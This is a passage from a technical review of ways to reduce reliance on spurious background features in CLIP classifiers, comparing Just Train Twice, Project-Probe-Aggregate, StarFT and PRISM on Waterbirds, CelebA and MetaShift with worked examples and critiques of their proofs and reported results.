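Kirichenko and colleagues keep the trained network and replace only its last layer, the linear classifier on top of the features. They fit the new layer by logistic regression on a small set of held-out images in which all groups are the same size, so the background no longer predicts the class. Fitting it on the training images works less well. With CLIP, the procedure amounts to fitting a linear probe on group-balanced embeddings.

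Retraining the last layer needs group labels on the held-out images, and the new layer may still use the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining can improve performance on the worst group while the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that a small vision transformer's results depend on whether the groups are cut to equal size, sampled equally often or weighted in the loss.

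If the training images have no group labels, someone has to guess the groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest version. They train a model by ERM for a limited number of steps and collect the training images *E* that it misclassifies. A second model then trains on all the images, with λ copies of each image in *E*:

$$
J(\theta)=\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y)
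$$

The first model learns the background before the exceptions, so if its training stops early enough, a gull among trees is likely to be in *E*. On four image and text datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM, closing 75% of the gap to Group DRO, and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues chose λ and the number of steps using worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels.

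### Projecting out the class

The quality of *E* depends on how biased the first model is. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, make it more biased on purpose. They put the text embeddings of the class prompts into the rows of a matrix *Z* and remove from each image embedding *x* everything that lies in the directions of those rows:

$$
\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z,\qquad f_b(x)=W_b\,\Pi x
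$$

Since *Z*Π = 0, every projected image has zero similarity to both "waterbird" and "landbird". A linear classifier *W*_b then learns to predict the class from the projected features. Its loss corrects for class size, because the classifier could otherwise lower the loss by favouring landbirds, the larger class.

Here is an example in two dimensions. The first coordinate is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for water and −1 for land. A single vector *z* of length one represents the class text, so the projection leaves one number per image:

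| Image | *z* = (1, 0) | *z* = (0.8, 0.6) | *z* = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Waterbird on land | −1 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Landbird on water | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In the first column, the text describes only the bird, so removing it leaves the background. A classifier that fits the two large groups then gets both minority groups wrong, as intended. In the second column, the text also partly describes the background. The minority images are still misclassified, but the majority images are so close to the boundary that a little noise would cause many of them to be misclassified too. In the third column, the text describes the background more strongly than the bird. A threshold at zero then classifies all four groups correctly, so the method finds no minority images.

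Proposition 1 of the paper gives a condition for the intended case, in a linear regression with core features and one spurious feature. Let γ be the weight of the spurious feature when all core features are available and γ′ its weight after the projection has removed some of them. Take the spurious feature and the contribution of the removed core features, and subtract from each whatever the remaining core features can predict. If *r*_s and *r*_o are the two leftovers,

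$$
\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s}
$$

The weight rises if the leftovers are positively correlated. Suppose the class depends only on the bird, so γ = 0, and the background agrees with the bird in 95% of images. The correlation is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and removing the bird completely raises the background's weight from 0 to 0.9. But if the remaining features contain a second, equally good description of the bird, *r*_o is zero and the weight doesn't change.

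That exception could matter in practice because, with two classes, the projection removes only two of the 1,024 dimensions of a ResNet-50 embedding, and the other 1,022 may well be enough to identify the bird. The proposition also assumes that the projection leaves the spurious feature unchanged, but the actual step projects the whole embedding, including the background. The proposition therefore explains why the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will. Zhu and colleagues also point out that CLIP's text encoder must have learned the classes, which is doubtful for a specific illness on an X-ray.

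### Predicting groups with an offset for their size

The second step divides each class into the images that the biased classifier got right and those it got wrong. For two classes, this gives four inferred groups. A new linear probe, trained on the full embeddings, predicts the group instead of the class. With ResNet-50, the probe has 4,096 parameters (four vectors of 1,024 weights), about 1/64 as many as a contrastive adapter.

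Without a correction, the probe would favour the large groups. The training loss therefore adds an offset to each group's score *h*_g that depends on the group's share β_g of the training images:

$$
\ell(g,x) = -\ln\frac{e^{h_g(x)+\tau\ln\beta_g}}{\sum_{g'}e^{h_{g'}(x)+\tau\ln\beta_{g'}}}
$$

If the groups on Waterbirds were known exactly and τ = 1, the offsets would be:

| Group | Training images | Offset ln β_g |
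|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | −0.32 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | −1.51 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | −3.26 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | −4.45 |

For a gull among trees, the score for "waterbird on land" must be 4.13 higher than the score for "landbird on land" for the two groups to be equally probable in training. The offset is gone at test time, but the probe keeps the extra margin it learned. With τ = 1.2, the value Zhu and colleagues use on Waterbirds, the required margin is 4.96.

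### Adding the weights, and the claim that this is optimal

The third step adds the weight vectors of the two groups in each class, which turns the group probe into an ordinary class classifier:

$$
w_y=\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}(y)}W_g
$$

Intuitively, if each group's weight vector were the sum of a bird part and a background part, the waterbird and landbird totals would both contain the land part and the water part. The background parts would then cancel when the classifier compares the two classes.

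Zhu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the resulting classifier is Bayes optimal (no classifier can do better) for the balanced group error, the plain mean of the error rates in all groups. The first part of their proof reaches the right rule. To minimize this error, choose the class with the largest sum of *P*(*g* | *x*)/*P*(*g*), which is proportional to the sum of its groups' likelihoods. In terms of the offset-corrected scores *s*_g, the optimal rule and the method's rule are

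$$
\text{optimal: } \arg\max_y\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}(y)}e^{s_g}\qquad\qquad
\text{method: } \arg\max_y\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}(y)}s_g
$$

The proof replaces sums of exponentials with sums of scores by treating an exponential as proportional to its exponent, which is false. Suppose an image scores 3 for waterbirds on water, −3 for waterbirds on land, 1 for landbirds on water and 0.5 for landbirds on land. The sums of scores are 0 for waterbirds and 1.5 for landbirds, so the method predicts "landbird". The sums of exponentials are 20.1 for waterbirds and 4.4 for landbirds, so the optimal prediction is "waterbird".

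The two rules do agree under an assumption that the proof does not state. If the score of each group splits into a class term and a background term, *s*_(y,a) = *A*_y + *B*_a, then

$$
\sum_a e^{A_y+B_a}=e^{A_y}\sum_a e^{B_a},\qquad \sum_a (A_y+B_a)=2A_y+\sum_a B_a
$$

and both rules choose the class with the larger *A*_y. In the counterexample, changing the background moves the waterbird scores by 6 and the landbird scores by only 0.5, so no such split exists.

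Waterbirds probably comes close to meeting the assumption, because its makers pasted each bird onto a separate background photograph. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's class scores on Waterbirds are roughly the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone, although they studied a different network and class scores instead of group scores. There is less reason to expect the scores to separate this way on CelebA, because its photographs are real and blond hair may look different on men and women. Adding the four exponentials in pairs would follow the theory without the assumption and take almost no extra computation, but the paper does not test it. Even an optimal classifier for the balanced error could do much worse on one group than on the others, because that error is an average over the four groups and does not measure the worst one.

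### How good the inferred groups are

Zhu and colleagues check the inferred groups on Waterbirds with CLIP ResNet-50. Recall is the share of the worst group that is among the mistakes, and precision is the share of the mistakes that belongs to the worst group. The recalls are exact multiples of 1/56, so the worst group must be the 56 waterbirds on land. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

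| Source of the mistakes | Recall | Precision | Worst-group images found | Other images included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 46.4% | 15.6% | 26 | about 141 |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 24.1% | 44 | about 139 |
| Projection | 80.4% | 44.3% | 45 | about 57 |

The projection finds only one more waterbird on land than Just Train Twice, but it has the advantage of including fewer than half as many other images. Those other images are probably waterbirds on water, with landbirds left out of the count, because zero-shot CLIP's average accuracy of 92.4% implies about 360 mistakes over both classes and the first row has only about 167. If so, more than half of the images in the inferred minority group of waterbirds still show the usual background.

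The paper attributes the first row to contrastive adapters. But on Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré chose their training pairs from clusters instead of zero-shot mistakes, so the row gives little information about the pairs used for their published score.

Training seems to work despite this much contamination. When Zhu and colleagues assigned random group labels within each class to some of the training images, worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as fewer than 10% of the images were affected. Half of these random labels are correct by chance, so at 10%, about 53 waterbirds on water would be in the wrong group, close to the 57 in the table.

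### Methods compared on the same encoders

The paper's main table compares all methods on CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-L/14. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Only Group DRO and last-layer retraining use group labels in training. Prompt calibration removes a described bias from the text embeddings, which requires knowing the spurious attribute.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | MetaShift, ResNet-50 | MetaShift, ViT-L/14 |
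|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 75.1% (83.8%) | 90.8% (96.4%) | 84.1% (89.5%) | 88.3% (91.2%) | 83.2% (87.3%) | 93.9% (97.4%) |
| Last-layer retraining | 73.2% (83.8%) | 89.7% (97.8%) | 80.0% (92.8%) | 85.6% (90.8%) | 83.1% (88.3%) | 92.3% (97.0%) |
| Zero-shot | 54.2% (92.4%) | 26.5% (88.2%) | 55.0% (88.0%) | 27.0% (85.9%) | 86.2% (95.4%) | 93.2% (96.2%) |
| Linear probe, ERM | 7.9% (93.5%) | 65.9% (97.6%) | 11.9% (94.7%) | 28.3% (94.7%) | 75.4% (94.4%) | 84.6% (96.7%) |
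| WiSE-FT | 49.8% (91.0%) | 65.9% (97.6%) | 85.6% (88.6%) | 80.0% (87.4%) | 86.2% (95.4%) | 93.9% (97.2%) |
| Prompt calibration | 74.0% (78.7%) | 68.8% (84.5%) | 82.2% (84.4%) | 76.1% (86.2%) | 86.2% (94.8%) | 92.7% (96.2%) |
| Just Train Twice | 61.7% (90.6%) | 83.6% (97.3%) | 60.2% (79.9%) | 75.6% (93.3%) | 78.5% (89.4%) | 91.2% (94.2%) |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% (89.4%) | 86.9% (96.2%) | 90.0% (90.7%) | 84.6% (90.4%) | 77.9% (85.5%) | 91.3% (93.4%) |
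| CFR | 76.9% (77.6%) | 88.2% (96.8%) | 73.7% (81.1%) | 84.8% (87.8%) | 81.5% (89.5%) | 93.7% (95.5%) |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 84.3% (88.3%) | 87.2% (94.6%) | 91.1% (92.1%) | 90.4% (91.0%) | 90.8% (94.7%) | 94.8% (96.8%) |

Zhu and colleagues report ResNet-50 gains over CFR of 7.4, 17.4 and 9.3 points. But the contrastive adapter does better than CFR on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the gains over it are 0.6 and 1.1 points. On MetaShift, the best competing methods reach 86.2%, which fits 56 correct answers on the 65 outdoor cats, the smallest test group. The new method's 90.8% fits 59, so its lead there is probably three photographs. With ViT-L/14, CFR is a point ahead on Waterbirds. The new method's only large lead over every competitor that doesn't use training group labels is 5.6 points, on CelebA with ViT-L/14. The table has no error bars.

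Many of the other entries match figures from earlier papers, including the doubtful 49.8% for WiSE-FT, so sharing an encoder removes one source of disagreement but leaves the differences in tuning. The methods that use group labels don't set an upper limit on performance either. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining scores 11 points below Project-Probe-Aggregate, although both end in a linear classifier on the same embeddings. This may be due to a shortage of data. The validation set has only 133 images of waterbirds on land, so cutting every group to that size leaves 532 images to train a classifier on 1,024-dimensional embeddings.

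Waterbirds scores for three more encoders allow a broader comparison with the scores that Zhang and Ré reported:

| Encoder | Contrastive adapter | Project-Probe-Aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80.7% | 83.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 86.9% | 87.2% |

With 642 test images, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so none of the five leads is convincing on its own, but all five favor the simpler method. It is at least as good as the other method and doesn't need a contrastive loss.

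On Living-17, which has no spurious attribute, Project-Probe-Aggregate reaches 65.0% with ResNet-50. This is higher than the contrastive adapter's 62.0%, but the comparison omits Zhang and Ré's ordinary ERM-trained adapter, which had reached 70.7%.

Like competing methods, the method uses group labels on the validation images to choose the checkpoint, and Zhu and colleagues also tuned τ over five values. With τ fixed at 1, the value their theory supports, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 84.3% to 82.7%, while average accuracy rises from 88.3% to 91.3%. They still call this result state of the art, but the contrastive adapter's 83.7% is higher.

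BAR, a dataset of six actions that each usually take place in one kind of location, has no validation set, so they kept the last checkpoint. Worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 was 76.8%, compared with 74.4% for zero-shot CLIP and 54.9% for the ERM probe. These figures fit 63, 61 and 45 correct answers among the 82 test images of throwing. Without validation labels, the method avoids the ERM probe's large drop in accuracy but hardly improves on CLIP's zero-shot classifier.

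### What each step contributes

Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using CLIP ResNet-50. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM probe | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| Projection, no offset | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Offset, no projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Projection and offset | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Offset with true group labels | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

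On Waterbirds, most of the gain comes from the offset. Without the projection, a probe that takes its groups from ordinary mistakes reaches 81.6%. This is 20 points more than Just Train Twice, which upweights the same kind of mistakes instead of using an offset. The projection adds 2.7 points on Waterbirds and 21 points on CelebA. True group labels would add at most another 2.5 points, so better guesses about the groups could improve this method only slightly on these datasets.

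Zhu and colleagues tried four alternatives to the linear probe and found little or no gain. On Waterbirds, the probe reached 84.3%, compared with 83.7% for fine-tuning the full model, 83.4% for a two-layer network, 83.0% for learned prompts and 78.2% for an adapter. On CelebA, the adapter and full fine-tuning beat the probe by less than a point. The strong results from a linear classifier strengthen the earlier evidence about what CLIP's frozen embeddings contain.

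### Later results

Few later papers use the same set-up. *SegDebias (2025)* tests CLIP ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, but it uses segmentation to correct each image at test time instead of training a classifier. It raises worst-group accuracy from 41.5% to 50.2%. This is far below the 83.5% that Project-Probe-Aggregate reaches with the same encoder, but SegDebias needs no labelled training images.

D2CP is the closest match among trained methods. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built it on a frozen ViT-B/16 in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*. A diffusion model (a network that learns to generate images by removing noise) first splits each image into separate concepts, and the method infers groups from the concepts that most influence a biased classifier. It then learns two sets of prompts, one to produce features for the class and one to produce features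 for the spurious attribute, and projects each set of features away from the other's classifier. Worst-group accuracy is 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA.

Zhao and colleagues compare D2CP's results with 87.2% and 91.1% for Project-Probe-Aggregate, but the first figure comes from ViT-L/14 and the second from ResNet-50. Project-Probe-Aggregate scores 84.4% on Waterbirds with ViT-B/16, so D2CP's lead there would be 6.4 points instead of 3.6. That comparison is fair only if both networks start from the same pretrained weights, and two networks called ViT-B/16 may not. D2CP's score also depends heavily on extra group labels that another method infers. Without them it drops to 83.3%, but it rises to 90.4% if the true attribute replaces the one D2CP infers.

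Networks trained on the task itself score higher. CHORD, from *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reaches 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and no group labels, even for validation. In the same table, last-layer retraining reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds and Just Train Twice reaches 86.7%, respectively 20 and 25 points above their scores on frozen CLIP ResNet-50. The set-up alone can therefore affect the score more than the choice of method.

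Li and colleagues also tested the assumption that a model's mistakes reveal the minority group, since a model may also misclassify an image because the label is wrong or the object is hard to see. When they retrained the classifier on CelebA with batches balanced between the ERM model's mistakes and its correct answers, worst-group accuracy was 44.4%, slightly below ERM's 47.2%. They then rescaled the features so that the two parts of each class move together, and kept a misclassified image only if the rescaling brought it closest to the centre of its own class. Using the same mistakes, this check and their usual retraining procedure gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.3%.

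## Using a language model's list of things to ignore

Methods that learn from a classifier's mistakes need labelled photographs, including some in which the bird and the background don't match. A language model can suggest what might mislead a classifier without any photographs, because its training text often mentions camels together with deserts, for example. StarFT and PRISM, both published in 2025, turn such suggestions into descriptions of spurious features for CLIP. StarFT fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and uses the descriptions to regularize the training. PRISM leaves CLIP unchanged and learns a transformation of its embeddings from text alone.

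### How StarFT uses the list

Kim and colleagues obtained their list from GPT-3.5. They first asked it for possible spurious correlations in natural images and got one-word answers such as "background", "texture" and "resolution". For each answer, they asked three times for 20 keywords and removed the duplicates. Finally, GPT-3.5 attached each keyword to "a photo of a [class]". The resulting backgrounds include "in the mountains", "on the beach", "in the forest and woods" and "under a blue sky". They didn't name a class or dataset in any request, so the same list can be used for every task.

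StarFT builds on FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), which fully fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders with a plain contrastive loss. StarFT gives every image in the batch a second caption that includes a randomly chosen spurious description, as in "a photo of a cat in the mountains". The description doesn't have to match the image.

Write *x*ᵢ for the embedding of image *i*, *s*ⱼ for the embedding of the extended caption of image *j*, and *c*(*i*) for the class of image *i*. StarFT converts the similarities between an image and the extended captions of all other classes into probabilities:

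$$
q_i(j)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\,c(k)\neq c(i)}e^{x_i\cdot s_k/\tau}}\qquad\text{for } c(j)\neq c(i)
$$

This is a masked softmax, where the mask removes captions of the image's own class. The original CLIP model, which stays frozen, gives a second set of probabilities *q̃*ᵢ for the same images and captions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and StarFT adds it to the contrastive loss:

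$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{Star}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\tilde q_i(j)\log\frac{\tilde q_i(j)}{q_i(j)},\qquad
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Star}}
$$

On ImageNet, λ starts at 0.5 and falls linearly during training.

In an invented example with τ = 0.01, an image shows a cat on sand, and fine-tuning has made the image's embedding more similar to texts about beaches.

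| Extended caption | Similarity, original | Probability, original | Similarity, fine-tuned | Probability, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a dog in the snow" | 0.22 | 66.5% | 0.22 | 42.2% |
| "a photo of a goldfish on the beach" | 0.20 | 9.0% | 0.22 | 42.2% |
| "a photo of a truck in the mountains" | 0.21 | 24.5% | 0.21 | 15.5% |

The divergence is 0.27. Its gradient with respect to each similarity is (*q* − *q̃*)/τ, so the next update lowers the similarity to the goldfish caption and raises the other two.

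This term doesn't mark the beach as irrelevant. If the original model already matched sandy pictures to the word "beach" too strongly, the term preserves that. The captions also differ in their class names, so the term restrains changes in how the model relates cats to goldfish as well as to beaches. It doesn't restrain changes in the similarity between the cat and its own captions. Kim and colleagues added the mask for tasks on which CLIP initially performs poorly. When identifying animals in camera-trap photographs, for example, CLIP's initial accuracy is only 8.7%, so its confidence in the right class isn't worth preserving. With the mask, accuracy on photographs from new cameras rose from 35.0% to 37.1%.

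### Testing on Waterbirds without training on it

Kim and colleagues tested the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and on four shifted versions of ImageNet: artistic renditions, sketches, photographs that earlier networks misclassified, and a newly collected test set. In the table, ordinary fine-tuning trains the image encoder and a classification layer. Two other methods, CAR-FT and CaRot, restrain fine-tuning. CAR-FT keeps the model's response to general context prompts close to the original, and CaRot keeps the model close to a running average of its own weights.

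| Training on ImageNet | ImageNet | Four shifted versions, mean | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 59.5% | 87.1% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 85.6% | 27.1% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% | 87.2% | 21.5% |
| CAR-FT | 81.9% | 62.5% | 86.6% | 24.8% |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 63.4% | 89.5% | 27.1% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% | 90.1% | 40.2% |

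(The published mean for CaRot is 63.7%, but its four scores average 63.4%.)

On ImageNet, StarFT mostly prevents a loss of accuracy. FLYP lowers accuracy on artistic renditions from 77.7% to 71.4%, while StarFT keeps it at 77.7%. With the larger ViT-L/14, StarFT reaches 86.4% on ImageNet and 76.1% on the shifted versions, compared with 86.2% and 72.8% for FLYP.

The Waterbirds result is different because StarFT ends 14.3 points above the original model. The 25.9% figure is unusually low for this encoder, but all six rows come from the same set-up, and the difference is too large to be explained by sampling error.

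The paper reports how FLYP's accuracy changed in every group. It rose by 0.2 points for landbirds on land and 0.9 for waterbirds on water, and fell by 4.9 for landbirds on water and 4.4 for waterbirds on land. Accuracy therefore rose on matching backgrounds and fell on mismatched ones, as expected if the model had come to rely slightly more on the background. The four changes add up to 0.1 points when weighted by each group's share of the training set. This matches FLYP's change in average accuracy, so the averages in the table are adjusted averages.

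StarFT's improvement on waterbirds on land accounts for less than 0.2 points of the 3.0-point rise in average accuracy. If accuracy on landbirds stayed the same, accuracy on waterbirds on water must have risen by about 13 points, nearly as much as on waterbirds on land. The fine-tuned model would then recognize waterbirds better on both backgrounds, or just predict "waterbird" more often, and the accuracy gap between backgrounds for waterbirds would be about as wide as before.

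The comparison with CaRot is more favourable to StarFT. Under the same assumption, CaRot gained about 11 points on waterbirds on water but only 1 on waterbirds on land, so StarFT's advantage is almost entirely on waterbirds on land, where the background is misleading. The estimate is fragile because a one-point change for landbirds on land shifts the result for waterbirds on water by more than three points. Checking it would require StarFT's accuracy on each of the four groups.

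### Why a restraint can raise accuracy

A model trained with a loss that ties it to its starting point can still improve on that point because training also includes a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss teaches the model to recognize the pelicans, albatrosses and many other birds in ImageNet's labelled photographs. The model can also use the water and trees in those photographs to lower this loss.

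Suppose that, for a gull among trees, the bird adds 1.0 to the score for "waterbird" and the trees subtract 1.2. The total is −0.2, so the original model predicts "landbird". If fine-tuning strengthens both effects by half, the total falls to 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3. If StarFT lets the effect of the bird grow but holds the effect of the trees at its old level, the total is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, and the prediction is correct. FLYP's small loss and StarFT's larger gain are both consistent with this explanation. It also implies that StarFT can stop a model from learning more of a shortcut but cannot remove what the model learned in pretraining. With StarFT, a gap of 50 points between average and worst-group accuracy remains.

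This explanation holds only if the restraint acts on the background in particular. The ablations, in which Kim and colleagues added the parts of the method one by one, give little evidence that it does.

| Training | ImageNet | Four shifted versions, mean |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| With the restraint on plain captions | 80.4% | 63.2% |
| With random words added to the captions | 82.3% | 63.8% |
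| With spurious descriptions added instead | 82.7% | 64.2% |
| With the mask and a falling λ as well | 82.9% | 64.4% |

Of the 3.8-point gain on the shifted versions, 2.6 points come from keeping the model close to the original on plain captions such as "a photo of a cat". Random words add another 0.6 points, and the meaning of the spurious descriptions accounts for 0.4.

Random words probably help because they separate the two parts of the training. The contrastive loss has to change how images relate to the plain captions, and a restraint on those same captions works against that change, which explains the drop to 80.4% on ImageNet. Applying the restraint to longer captions instead lets the contrastive loss change that relationship more freely.

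The content of the list hardly matters in the other ablations either. A list of textures or a list of resolutions gives 64.7%, slightly more than the list of backgrounds, and all three lists together give 64.8%. Descriptions from Llama 3.3 instead of GPT-3.5 give 64.5%. The strength of the restraint matters more, with 63.1% at λ = 0.1 and 64.9% at λ = 1, although the larger value lowers the ImageNet score by 0.7 points.

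All of these ablations use ImageNet and its shifted versions, where backgrounds are only one of many difficulties. The words might matter much more on Waterbirds. CAR-FT and CaRot also constrain the model, but without spurious descriptions, and neither gains more than 1.2 points on the worst group. However, they differ from StarFT in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions. The random-word version wasn't tested on Waterbirds. If it also scored about 40% there, the language model's list would be unnecessary.

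### Removing a direction from the embeddings

PRISM grew out of a method that removes a described bias instead of preventing a model from learning it. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), Chuang, Jampani and colleagues wrote prompts that describe a bias, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and removed the directions of these prompts from CLIP's text embeddings. If the columns of a matrix *A* are the embeddings of the biased prompts, the orthogonal projection is

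$$
P = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top
$$

Project-Probe-Aggregate uses the same operation to remove the class and keep the background, whereas here the aim is the reverse.

A two-dimensional example shows what the projection can do. The first axis runs from land (negative) to water (positive), and the second from landbird (negative) to waterbird (positive). The text "waterbird" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and "landbird" has (−0.6, −0.8), so each class embedding encodes habitat as well as bird type. A photograph of a waterbird on land has the embedding (−0.8, 0.5).

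Before the projection, the similarity to "waterbird" is −0.48 + 0.40 = −0.08 and the similarity to "landbird" is 0.08, so the prediction is wrong. Removing the first axis turns the class texts into (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8) and the image into (0, 0.5). The similarities are now 0.40 and −0.40, so the prediction is right.

In practice, no prompt's embedding lies exactly along the first axis. The embedding of "water" might be (0.96, 0.28), since captions that mention water often concern waterbirds. The table includes this case and a second photograph, with embedding (0.8, 0.2), of a hard-to-see waterbird on water. A positive number in the table means the classifier predicts "waterbird".

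| Removed direction | Waterbird on land | Indistinct waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |

Removing (0.96, 0.28) corrects the first photograph but causes an error on the second, because water now counts slightly against "waterbird". Errors like this would lower average accuracy. In the last row, the removed direction coincides with the difference between the classes, so both class texts become zero and nothing separates waterbirds from landbirds.

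Chuang and colleagues warn that directions taken from prompts alone may be unstable and noisy, so they calibrate the projection matrix. Zhu and colleagues call this calibrated version "prompt calibration" in their comparison.

### What PRISM adds

In *PRISM*, Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025) use a language model to describe the bias. They give it the class names and ask which attributes might bias zero-shot classification with CLIP. The simpler of their two methods, PRISM-mini, embeds the answers, puts the embeddings into *A* and applies the formula above to both texts and images.

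Projecting the images as well makes no difference to an orthogonal projection. Since *P* is symmetric and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once,

$$
(Px)\cdot(Pt)=x^\top P^\top P\,t=x\cdot(Pt)
$$

If both methods rescale the class texts in the same way, PRISM-mini is the same as the uncalibrated method of Chuang and colleagues except for the words in *A*.

The full version, PRISM, uses sentences instead of single attributes. The language model writes scene descriptions with gaps for the class and the attribute, which give sentences about waterbirds on land, waterbirds on water and so on. PRISM then learns a matrix *P* from these sentences. Write *t*_(a,y) for the embedding of a sentence with attribute *a* and class *y*. Apart from constants, the loss is

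$$
L_{\text{LD}}=\sum_{y}\sum_{a\neq a'}\bigl[1-\cos(Pt_{a,y},\,Pt_{a',y})\bigr]+\sum_{a}\sum_{y\neq y'}\max\bigl\{0,\ \cos(Pt_{a,y},\,Pt_{a,y'})-m\bigr\}
$$

The first part pulls together sentences with the same class and different backgrounds. The second pushes apart sentences with the same background and different classes if their similarity exceeds the margin *m*. Contrastive adapters aim for the same kinds of pairs but need labelled photographs to form them. (The printed formula omits *P* and has plain inner products. *P* must be there because nothing else can change, and without rescaling to length one, the first part could fall without limit as the entries of *P* grew.)

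In the two-dimensional example, suppose the waterbird sentences have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) on water and (−0.8, 0.6) on land, and the landbird sentences have (0.8, −0.6) on water and (−0.8, −0.6) on land. Two sentences about the same bird have a similarity of −0.28, which gives a loss of 1.28 per pair. If *P* shrinks the first axis to a quarter of its length, the similarity rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.2. A matrix that mapped all four sentences to the same point would reduce this loss to zero, but each pair of sentences from different classes would then have a loss of 1 − *m*, or 0.4 at the margin of 0.6 that worked best on both datasets.

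Unlike the orthogonal projection, the learned matrix can weaken a direction without deleting it. It can also adjust to class texts that overlap with the background, because the second part of the loss penalizes any reduction in the difference between classes.

### PRISM's results

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Molahasani and colleagues averaged their own results over three runs.

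| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.4% (89.3%) | 72.8% (87.6%) | 38.3% (92.8%) | 75.8% (82.4%) |
| Biased prompts, orthogonal | 45.3% (86.4%) | 71.1% (87.0%) | 48.1% (83.6%) | 61.4% (86.4%) |
| Biased prompts, calibrated | 68.8% (84.5%) | 76.1% (86.2%) | 74.0% (78.7%) | 82.2% (84.4%) |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5% (92.6%) | 82.6% (84.4%) | 62.0% (91.7%) | 70.3% (79.2%) |
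| PRISM | 84.2% (93.6%) | 84.0% (86.9%) | 70.2% (91.9%) | 83.3% (89.0%) |

PRISM scores 84.2% on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, which is impressive for a method that trains on no images. Contrastive adapters and Project-Probe-Aggregate, which need labelled photographs, reach about 87% with the same encoder. A better threshold between the classes might give this encoder about 67%. PRISM's score is well above that, but PRISM-mini's 69.5% is only slightly above it.

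The second and fourth rows differ by 24 points on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, although both use an orthogonal projection. Unless the two set-ups differ in some other way, the gain comes from the wording of the removed attributes. In StarFT's ablations, however, wording had little effect. This makes sense because StarFT only limits how far training can move the model, while a projection removes whatever directions its words define.

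PRISM beats PRISM-mini by 1.4 to 14.7 points in every column. It replaces attributes with whole sentences and the formula with a learned matrix, so the table can't show which change helps more.

On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the calibrated projection has higher worst-group accuracy, while PRISM has much higher average accuracy. Molahasani and colleagues suggest that a weaker encoder entangles birds with backgrounds, and that spurious features are harder to find without predefined prompts in this case. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is less so because the language model receives only class names, so its list doesn't depend on the encoder.

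The PRISM paper's claim that its method improves every group on both datasets conflicts with the table. Average accuracy on CelebA with ViT-L/14 falls by 0.7 points, which can't happen if all four groups improve and their weights stay the same. On Waterbirds, the two published figures imply an accuracy between 91% and 97% for landbirds on land, a group that CLIP ViT-L/14 normally classifies with about 99% accuracy.

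PRISM needs no images for training, but someone without labelled images would have to guess its settings and would probably get lower scores. The learning rate is 0.1 for Waterbirds and 0.01 for CelebA, and worst-group accuracy depends on the margin and on the number of sentences, declining if there are too many sentences.

### Sentences as a substitute for images

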